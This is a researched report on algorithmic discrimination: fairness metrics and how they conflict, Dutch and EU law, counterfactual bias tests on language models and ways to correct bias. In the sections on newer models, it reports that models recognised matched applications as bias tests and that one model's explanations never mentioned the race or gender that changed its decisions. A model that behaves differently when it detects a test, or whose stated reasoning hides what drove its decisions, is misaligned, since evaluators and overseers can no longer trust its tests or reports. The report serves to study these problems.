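Reviewers often follow a biased recommendation, so organisations have good reason to prevent the bias before anyone uses the system. Many have published ethics principles for this purpose. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that governments, companies and other bodies had released more than 600 guidelines, policy recommendations and strategy reports on AI.

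Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) selected 84 AI ethics documents in five European languages and looked for common themes. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, transparency appeared in 87% of them, justice and fairness in 81%, avoiding harm and responsibility in 71% each, privacy in 56%, dignity in 15% and solidarity in 7%. There was much less agreement on what these principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice. Another survey, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), found that 17 guidelines covered fairness but only four covered certification of AI products, which would let an outsider check whether a product met the principle.

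### From a value to a number

Suppose a public agency uses software to select people for checks and adopts the principle of fairness. It has to turn that principle into a requirement, for example that the software must not burden men or women unfairly. It then needs a measure of the burden, a limit on how much the burden may differ between men and women, and a person who decides what to do when the difference exceeds that limit.

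The choice of measure alone can reverse the conclusion. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, gives an invented example in which software selects 40% of men and 20% of women. Among people who broke a rule, it selects 60% of the men and 50% of the women. Among those who did not, it selects 10% of each sex. These rates imply that 60% of the men and 25% of the women broke a rule. For 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the measures used earlier give the following results.

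| Measure | Men | Women | Who looks worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 400 of 1,000 = 40% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% | Men |
| False positive rate | 40 of 400 = 10% | 75 of 750 = 10% | Neither |
| False positive share | 40 of 1,000 = 4% | 75 of 1,000 = 7.5% | Women |
| False discovery rate | 40 of 400 = 10% | 75 of 200 = 37.5% | Women |

All four rows describe the same software. A guideline that requires only fairness gives the agency no reason to prefer one row to another, so the agency has to decide what the harm is. If being checked is itself a burden, the selection rate matters. Dutch law treats selection for a check as a disadvantage even when no penalty follows. If the harm is suspecting innocent people, the agency needs one of the error measures. Some of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed said their organisations describe the harm in plain language before they pick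 a measure.

The agency must also choose whom to compare. The general act in Dutch equal-treatment law does not yet list education level as a protected trait, but an organisation may want to test for it anyway. When an agency checks small businesses in one sector for fraud, the relevant comparison is with other businesses in that sector, because the ethnic make-up of business owners in the sector may differ from that of the whole population.

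Adjusting for a factor that explains a gap also requires deciding whether that factor justifies the gap. In a second invented example, a hiring tool selects 60% of men and 33% of women. Among applicants with little experience, it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, and among those with a lot of experience, it selects 80% of both. Experience therefore accounts for most of the gap, but it justifies the gap only if the job requires that much experience, which the selection rates can't show.

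No general threshold is available either. Weerts points out that the American four-fifths rule has no standing in the Netherlands, where judges weigh each case separately. How a gap is presented may also influence the decision. One interviewee noted that selection rates of 25% and 30% could be described as 5 percentage points apart or as a 20% difference.

Several interviewees said that developers should not make these choices, but felt that their organisations sometimes left developers with too much of the responsibility. Some organisations discuss the choices in teams that include other kinds of experts.

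### Why fairness measures do not settle the legal question

The institute had asked Weerts how far these statistical comparisons overlap with the legal test for discrimination. Using a protected trait such as sex as an input is normally direct discrimination, whatever the selection rates are. Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact in US law, occurs when a rule disadvantages a protected group and the organisation cannot show that the rule is a suitable, necessary and proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

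A comparison of groups can provide evidence for the first part of that test, the disadvantage. It can't prove discrimination, because the disadvantage may be justified. For example, software that predicts breast cancer risk will rightly select far more women than men for screening. Finding no gap doesn't rule out discrimination either, because the organisation may have tested the wrong groups or used the wrong comparison. Its error rates may also be unreliable. A fraud department, for example, usually knows the truth only about people it has already investigated.

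The justification depends on more than accuracy. If the records count honest mistakes as fraud, a model may predict what they label as fraud very accurately and still do little to catch actual fraud. It could also burden people who make more mistakes because Dutch is not their first language. A rule is unnecessary if a reasonable alternative would discriminate less, even if that alternative is slightly more expensive or less effective. Weerts thinks complex models will be difficult, perhaps impossible, to justify when they produce a gap between groups, because nobody can explain why the part that causes the gap is indispensable.

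Weerts is also sceptical of standard methods for removing bias, which maximise a model's accuracy while limiting some gap between groups. These methods do not distinguish between gaps caused by poor data on one group, prejudiced labels or real inequality. They may even close a gap in error rates by making more errors about the better-off group, which helps nobody. None of the 14 interviewees used these methods. Weerts recommends finding the cause of the gap first, then collecting better data or predicting something more relevant. When the gap reflects inequality in society, it can be hard to tell whether a correction prevents discrimination or amounts to preferential treatment, which Dutch law permits only in limited circumstances.

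College voor de Rechten van de Mens turned the report into guidance, *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026). Under the guidance, organisations should involve at least a lawyer, a data scientist and an expert in the relevant field. If they find that an algorithm selects a protected group too often without justification and cannot fix it, they may not use the algorithm. This is much more specific than most principles. The guidance also advises leaving out a variable when the statistics are too uncertain to judge it. That works well for a simple list of selection rules, but Weerts warns that a model trained on data can often rely on other proxies.

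### An experiment with a code of ethics

Even a vague principle might improve people's choices if reading it made them think about the consequences. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States and asked them to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

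All participants then decided what they would do in 11 situations, most of them based on questions that developers had posted online or on well-known scandals. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in any situation, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Among the professionals, 43% of those who had seen the code said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 38% of those who had not seen it.

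This is weak evidence that codes have no effect. There were 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, so a single comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more. In one situation about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same option, but even this gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. The students showed no such gap (45% and 47%), so it may well have been chance. The control group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement rather than with nothing. It measured what people said they would do after one reading, and discrimination was not among the topics taken from the online forum. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people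 had a code, while others found no effect.

Knowing about a real case was associated with a larger difference in students' answers. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the test-evading software, but 12 of the other 44 said they would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that examples from the news may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. But they did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may differ from the others in other ways.

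### What practitioners report

Recent evidence from inside organisations comes mostly from interviews. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), nine people who build or govern AI systems described their experience of bias. Many said their organisations enforced ethical standards only to a limited extent. They described internal fairness frameworks as fragmented and often disconnected from design work, and said deadlines and budgets weakened good intentions. Many wanted regulation because it would give them something firmer to cite when fairness conflicted with a deadline.

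Weerts's interviewees, who worked in or near the Dutch public sector, gave a more mixed account. All 14 compared how often the software selected different groups, and they compared its errors across groups when they had the data. But some said their organisations gave these tests low priority, and organisations worried about their reputation sometimes chose not to test at all. Interviewees also said there was too much guidance. A data protection assessment could take years, and long questionnaires, with parts irrelevant to the case, could turn into box-ticking. Many thought the essential task was instead to discuss whether the algorithm was justified.

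Both studies are small and rely on what people chose to tell an interviewer. Neither compares similar organisations with and without principles, so the studies can suggest why principles fail but can't show how often they fail or how much worse outcomes would be without them.

### Whether principles can work

Brent Mittelstadt argues in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that these difficulties are likely because AI development differs from medicine. The two fields have similar ethics principles, but doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health, owe those patients formal duties and can lose their licence for breaking them. AI developers have no comparable common aim, face few professional sanctions and mostly work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems judge. The field also lacks medicine's long experience of translating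 principles into practice. Developers may therefore agree on a word such as "fairness" but disagree about what it requires, and nobody has the authority to settle the disagreement.

Defenders of principles can accept all this and reply that a principle is only a starting point. Once a legislature makes it a duty, a standards body describes how to comply and an employer names a responsible person, it has the enforcement that Mittelstadt finds missing. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes how this happened with human oversight in the EU, which discussed it in non-binding ethics guidelines in 2019 and later made it compulsory for high-risk systems in the AI Act. On this view, principles should not be dismissed because a guideline changed nothing, just as equality should not be dismissed because a constitution needs courts to enforce it.

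The participants in the experiment on the ACM code faced no consequences for ignoring the code, so the experiment does not test this reply. Turning a principle into law is a better test, and the AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far.

### The AI Act's duties before release

The Act covers high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, public benefits and policing. Providers are the organisations that develop such systems or have them developed. Article 10 requires them to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Under Article 15, providers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. Discarding some records from heavily patrolled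 districts, as in the predictive policing study discussed earlier, would be one way to do this.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, and overriding or stopping the system. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the Act only partly turns this into a protection against unfairness. They criticise how it divides oversight duties between providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems), and note that it gives little detail on how to arrange oversight or how long it should last. The Act also mentions fairness only five times in 144 pages and never defines it in the binding text. The experiments on human reviewers suggest that people may follow a biased system even after being warned about it.

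Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. According to a note on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, this applies to public authorities and to deployers of systems that evaluate creditworthiness or set insurance prices. A private employer that buys a hiring tool would therefore usually not have to make this assessment.

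These duties do not yet apply because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the length of each delay.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
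| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans, added in 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring (16 months late) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (12 months late) |

The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the others. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised) is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Without the other standards, providers must work out for themselves what counts as an adequate check for bias, because Article 10 does not specify a measure or a threshold.

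In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. But critics who want stricter rules and those who want looser ones can both point out that nobody will know for another year whether the duties reduce discrimination.

The 2026 changes did address an obstacle that Weerts's interviewees had described. Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law generally forbids organisations to process, so some had tried postcodes as a substitute. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that it also covers deployers and providers of other AI systems, but only when strictly necessary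 to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, organisations may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Deletion protects privacy but could make it harder to check later whether the bias has returned.

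### Voluntary standards

Other standards describe a process without imposing legal duties. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the system and whom it affects), measure, and manage the risks found. Under IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias from an international engineering association, developers document their decisions about bias throughout a system's life in a "bias profile". Both make it easier to find out who chose a measure and why. Neither sets one threshold for every use, so an organisation could follow the process carefully and still choose a weak test.

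The Dutch technical agreement on profiling algorithms is narrower. About thirty organisations, including government bodies, universities and campaign groups, wrote it to explain how to apply fairness methods to software that selects people for checks. It is not binding either, according to *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site. Tim Peute of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which helps to protect fundamental rights under the AI Act, told Cursor that regulators should look beyond bias tests when they judge whether an organisation has dealt with the risk of discrimination.

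### Uses that some people would not automate

Better standards do not address the objection that some decisions should not involve such software at all. The AI Act bans a few practices, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Amnesty International would go further. According to Weerts's account in Cursor, it argues that the Dutch government has so clearly failed to use algorithms properly for tasks such as fraud detection that it might be better to stop altogether. In the childcare benefits scandal, for example, the tax authority's approach to fraud disproportionately harmed parents of non-Dutch origin. The argument assumes only that the government is unlikely to notice discrimination in time and that the people affected bear the harm from each new attempt, so it doesn't require every algorithm to be discriminatory.

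Weerts partly agrees, but thinks a government could do it properly in some cases. She adds that this may take so much development, upkeep and expert time that it is no longer efficient. She also thinks it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination completely, partly because it can be established only after it has happened. In remarks reported by NL Times, Sylvester, the chair of a Dutch state commission, says the burden is on the government to show that profiling works and does no harm.

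Stopping the software would not necessarily stop the discrimination. At DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, staff who selected students by hand for home visits chose those with a non-European migration background six times as often as other students. Random checks would avoid such preferences but would find fewer violations than an effective selection method. One of Weerts's interviewees suggested a remedy that involves no selection, which is to give people better information before they make a mistake. An agency could do this when a group attracts more checks because its members often submit the wrong details or don't know that they owe a payment.

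## Testing and correcting a system before release

The strongest argument for looking for bias before release is that a tester can give a model the same application under different names, and repeat the comparison thousands of times, before anyone's job depends on the result. The model has no memory of the first version unless someone supplies it. An employer cannot run the same test on a recruiter, who would notice the repeated application.

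Researchers call this a counterfactual test. The tester takes a case, changes only the protected trait or something that signals it, such as a name, and compares the outputs. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. They asked whether each applicant should advance to a phone interview. Only the pairs with different answers affect the gap:

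gap = (pairs where only the white applicant advanced − pairs where only the Black applicant advanced) ÷ all pairs

GPT-3.5, released in 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, or (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations, although they tested only one model from before 2024.

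Even when the average gap is small, many applicants can lose an interview because of their name. For one version of Meta's Llama, the name changed the answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, but most of these changes cancelled out, leaving an average gap of 3 points.

### What matched cases leave out

The result of a bias test depends on how the tester signals a user's demographic traits. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three language models for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit statement. Each type of cue changed the advice in almost the same way for Black and white users (a correlation of 0.98), but different cues for the same race had much less similar effects (0.66). GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour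 Black users with some cues and disadvantage them with others.

The result also depends on which output the tester examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and gave them to five mostly older models. All five models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average, but the jobs they recommended for the two versions differed only slightly in seniority. By contrast, most of the models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women when deciding whom to interview.

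Keita and colleagues first compared male and female versions that differed in name, title and pronouns, but also described the men in more assertive words, such as "decisive", and the women in warmer ones. When both versions used the same descriptive words, the name, title and pronouns still raised men's salaries in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. A tester who changes several things at once may therefore attribute the effect of the descriptive words to the name.

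A more basic limit is that counterfactual tests check for disparate treatment and can miss disparate impact. The health-care algorithm that predicted spending did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's recorded race could not have changed the score, and the algorithm would have passed. To find that kind of disparity, a tester has to choose a measure and compare real groups, whose records differ in many ways.

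### Why the measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), by Alexandra Chouldechova, connects the main measures in one equation. Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p. If the system finds a share TPR of the true cases, it correctly flags N × p × TPR people. PPV is the share of flagged people who are true cases, or 1 minus the false discovery rate, so for each person correctly flagged there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV people wrongly flagged. Dividing the number wrongly flagged by the N × (1 − p) people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate, FPR:

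FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × TPR

The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
| True cases found (TPR) | 300 of 500 = 60% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| Flagged people who are true cases (PPV) | 300 of 375 = 80% | 120 of 150 = 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 75 of 500 = 15% | 30 of 800 = 3.75% |

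The system finds true cases equally well in both groups (equal true positive rates), and a flag is equally reliable in both (equal positive predictive values). Yet an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged, only because the base rates differ. For COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If COMPAS had met both conditions, its false positive rate would have been about 63% higher for Black defendants than for white ones.

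The result rules out making all three measures equal at once. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives two exceptions: equal base rates and perfect prediction. The equation also allows a system that misses some true cases but never flags anyone wrongly, since its false positive rate is zero in both groups. Any two of the measures can still be made equal, but this involves a trade-off.

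| Measures made equal | TPR in A and B | PPV in A and B | FPR in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and PPV | 60%, 60% | 80%, 80% | 15%, 3.75% |
| TPR and FPR | 60%, 60% | 80%, 50% | 15%, 15% |
| PPV and FPR | 15%, 60% | 80%, 80% | 3.75%, 3.75% |

The result also does not rule out near-equality. Bell and Bynum (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show that many models nearly satisfy all three conditions when the base rates differ moderately and a small margin is acceptable. For example, if two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, true positive rates of 60% and 62%, and positive predictive values of 80% and 77%, their false positive rates are 15% and 12.3%, so the groups differ by no more than three points on any of the three conditions.

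Equal selection rates are harder to combine with the other measures. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) lists proofs that, if base rates differ between groups, scores with the same distribution in each group cannot also be equally reliable in each. Such scores can have equal error rates across groups only if they are useless for prediction.

### Reweighting, constraints and separate thresholds

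Once a developer has chosen a measure, there are three common points at which to correct the system. Reweighting changes the data before training. In the branch whose managers interviewed 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, the overall interview rate was 45%. The developer gives each example this weight:

weight = number expected if group and outcome were unrelated ÷ actual number

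| Examples | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, interviewed | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| A, not interviewed | 50 | 55 | 1.10 |
| B, interviewed | 40 | 45 | 1.125 |
| B, not interviewed | 60 | 55 | 0.917 |

The developer then trains the model as usual, except that an error on an example with a weight of 1.125 counts 1.125 times as much as it would unweighted. In the weighted data, both groups have an interview rate of 45%. The model's selection rates may still differ, because applicants' other details differ by group. The weights are also calculated as if the whole gap were unjust, which reduces accuracy if some of it reflects real differences in suitability. Amsterdam used reweighting on a welfare model, but the improvement did not hold in a live pilot. A legal advantage of reweighting is that the finished model can apply one rule to everyone without data on anyone's group, although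 the developer needs that data for training.

A fairness constraint acts during training. The developer chooses a measure and a limit, such as a difference in selection rates of at most two points, and looks for the most accurate model within it. One method trains a series of models, each with different penalties for errors in each group, and compares their accuracy and gaps. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, describe an earlier study of US mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am-nuai. Its constraint had these effects:

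| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 17.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Black applicants approved | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Other applicants approved | 148,611 | 157,679 |

Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and 15 points for Black applicants, and the false positive rate rose by 362%. The data recorded whether lenders had approved each application, not whether borrowers repaid. A false positive was therefore an approval of an application that a past lender had refused, and the study could not measure how many of these applicants would have defaulted or how much lenders would have lost.

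US courts might object to a fairness constraint because it aims at particular results by race or sex. Setting the constraint before release should make it easier to defend, because no one loses a result they have already earned, as the firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano* did after taking their exam. The EEOC's 2023 advice also implies that this timing helps, though it does not bind courts.

An organisation can set a different score threshold for each group without retraining the model. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B score above 70, it could lower group B's threshold until 50% pass. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* notes that the best decision rule with equal selection rates generally requires group-specific thresholds. But equalising one measure across groups can make another unequal. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) calculates that COMPAS scores would be equally reliable for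 both sexes with thresholds of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. The false positive rates would then be 39% for men and 9% for women.

Of the three corrections, separate thresholds are the most clearly restricted by law. If group B's threshold is 62, an applicant who scores 65 passes or fails depending on their group. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited US employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate thresholds also require the employer to know each applicant's group when making the decision, which the other two corrections can avoid.

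### Looking for a fairer model that is just as accurate

A developer may be able to avoid these trade-offs by choosing a different model. Two models can each be right about 80 of 100 applicants but wrong about different people, and one may have a smaller gap between groups. Emily Black and colleagues, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, say that a given problem almost always has multiple equally accurate models. They argue that developers and the organisations using their models should have to look for less discriminatory ones. Such a model could also serve as the equally effective alternative in a US disparate-impact case.

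To begin the search, the developer trains many versions with different inputs, settings and random starting points. The developer discards those that are clearly less accurate than the best, then picks the one with the smallest gap. The developer should test that version again on new data, because one version among 200 may have an unusually small gap by luck, and its gap will probably be larger in the second test.

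Several models can be equally accurate without any of them having a much smaller gap in selection rates between groups. In any group, the selection rate can differ from the base rate by no more than the error rate. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 20%, and a model is wrong about 10% of each group. It must select at least 40% of the first group and at most 30% of the second, so the gap cannot fall below 10 points. A perfectly accurate model would have a gap of 30 points. The more accurate a model is, the less a developer can reduce its gap, as long as accuracy is measured against the same labels.

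### Whether fairness costs accuracy in criminal justice

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a model's accuracy should not be measured against labels that are themselves biased. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a violent crime, but tools such as COMPAS predict rearrest, including for minor offences. They cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users in the US but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model can get worse at predicting arrests without getting worse at predicting crime.

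Researchers trained models on the COMPAS data and compared the most accurate one with one that had nearly equal selection rates across groups. Measured accuracy was 31% lower for Black people and 4.5% lower for others in the second model. The researchers contend that critics of fairness constraints mistake this drop for a loss of public safety.

The article's error counts conflict with its description of the results. It defines a false positive as someone wrongly classified as high-risk, and reports that false positives among Black people rose from 107 to 250 while false negatives fell from 63 to 2. It then says that low-risk people became extremely unlikely to get a high-risk prediction, which fits only if the false positive and false negative counts are swapped. If so, across everyone in the data, the model with the constraint wrongly labeled 87 fewer people high-risk, but gave a low-risk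 label to 190 more people whom police later rearrested.

Whether those 190 cases would be a drawback depends on how many of the people had committed a crime, especially a violent one. Arrest data cannot settle this, so critics have no basis for treating every rearrest as a crime. For the same reason, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cannot show that the constrained model predicts crime as well as the original did. Equalising selection rates may also overcorrect, because it removes differences associated with factors such as criminal history as well as the effect of race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that race raised risk scores by 12% to 19% after accounting for such factors. A smaller correction would be easier to defend, unless the differences in criminal history also come from biased policing.

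### Hiring tests that miss bias until someone adds detail

Language models are easy to test with matched résumés, but the tests usually leave out most of the other information a real employer would supply. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked commercial and open models whether to interview applicants, changing the names to signal race and gender. They first used simple prompts, each with one of four instructions to avoid bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to detailed fairness principles. With these prompts, the gaps between racial and gender groups were close to zero.

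Even with anti-bias instructions in place, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between demographic groups when the prompt included a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. The bias consistently favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, and it persisted without the diversity language in the company description.

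The details also interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. Information about Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in three commercial models that answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, but returned when the top-10% rule was added. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned either, so reading them did not reveal the bias. Deleting names would not be enough, because membership of an alumni group at a historically Black university also produced a gap.

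Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads. They did this in four steps:

1. Run the model on texts that signal different races or genders, and average its internal numbers for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction in which the groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction.
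4. As the model reads a real application, move its internal numbers to the midpoint, leaving everything else unchanged.

The edited list is v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction (of length 1), v·u is the position along it, and b is the midpoint. If the two groups average 1 and 5, the midpoint is 3, and the edit moves an application at 4.5 to 3. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using artificial examples, but the edit also worked on real résumés and on the university clue. The remaining bias was usually below 1 point and always below 2.5.

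The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It also requires access to a model's internals, which an employer using a closed commercial model does not have. The tests covered only two races and two genders, and usually lacked a detailed job description. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that such edits, learned on one task, significantly reduced bias in seven of eight combinations of edit and dataset, but one edit increased bias at high strength.

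### Tests on newer models

Two 2026 studies report more favourable results for newer models, though neither repeats the realistic conditions. Gao and colleagues used a short prompt with the employer's name but no culture description or top-10% rule. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

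The finding is strongest for hiring, where a follow-up ruled out a ranking penalty for Black names larger than about a twentieth of a position. The lending and triage tests were not sensitive enough to rule out an effect as large as the one found in earlier research. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by about a tenth of a position, a change at least as large as any demographic effect.

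Vohra and Ravikiran also found a problem with the simplest counterfactual test. The models always ranked four applications as equal when only the name differed, but they did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties were not evidence of racial fairness. When asked openly what the otherwise identical applications were for, the models called them a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore relied on rankings of applicants with different qualifications, which the models seldom recognised as a test.

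*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used résumés from Karvonen and Marks and found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups, although internal signals that affect hiring did differ. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) found that changing the stated place or year, the writing style, or the supposed observer shifted measured bias in 13 models. Its hiring and lending examples were exploratory, but they support testing with the context an organisation will use.

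A model can also pass a bias test while retaining information that could later cause bias. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested the open model Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved Black and white applicants at similar rates, but the difference between its internal representations of them grew as it processed the application. Amplifying this difference and putting it back into the model's middle layers reversed nearly all the decisions in one direction. The interventions were up to 40 times as strong as the average natural difference, so they do not show that ordinary use would be biased. But retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's parameters also produced consistent bias, so developers should repeat the test after even a small update.

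Some corrections leave the model itself unchanged. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men when asked for a chief executive. OpenAI then secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but anyone who ran the same model without the added words would still have got mostly white men.

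### Why a passed test may not hold in use

Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, distinguish internal validity, which concerns whether the design or a confounding factor explains a result, from external validity, which concerns whether the result holds outside the test. Counterfactual tests have good internal validity because only the tested attribute changes between the two cases, but they do not ensure external validity.

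A change in the population is one common reason that test results from before release don't hold in use. Suppose a system finds 60% of true cases and wrongly flags 15% of other people. With a base rate of 50%, 80% of its flags are correct. If the organisation uses it where the base rate is 20%, only half are correct, although the model and its 60% and 15% rates are unchanged. A shift that affects only one group would create a gap between groups in how often flags are correct, which the original test could not have found.

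A system that passes two groups at equal rates in testing may stop doing so if its threshold changes. Suppose a company scores applicants from two groups that both average 60 points, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 points in group A and 10 in group B. A threshold of 60 passes half of each group, so a test at that threshold would find equal pass rates. If the company later receives more applications and raises the threshold to 80, 16% of group A will pass but only 2% of group B.

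Even a faithful test gives uncertain results when groups are small. If 25 of 50 people from a minority pass, the true selection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. If the majority's rate is 50%, the impact ratio would then range from 0.72 to 1.28, so the test cannot show whether the tool violates the four-fifths rule. Dividing 1,000 applicants by two sexes, six ethnic groups and three age bands leaves an average of 28 people in each combination.

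Testing more people does not help if the tester looks only at the average. Maghool and Ceravolo mention Simpson's paradox, in which combining several sets of data reverses a pattern. For example, a tool might screen applicants for two jobs as follows.

| | Passed from A | Passed from B |
|---|---|---|
| Job with a low bar | 16 of 20 = 80% | 48 of 80 = 60% |
| Job with a high bar | 32 of 80 = 40% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
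| Both jobs | 48 of 100 = 48% | 52 of 100 = 52% |

Group B is 20 points behind for each job but 4 points ahead overall, because most of its members applied for the job that was easier to get. Pooling likewise hid large disparities in some of the models that the hiring vendor pymetrics had tried to debias.

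## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it, consulted outsiders and then tried it on real applicants for three months. The project is about as thorough a test of measures taken before deployment as any on record. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of public-sector systems in use. Amsterdam, however, gave its code and several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. The city also ran the newsroom's tests on personal data that it could not legally share.

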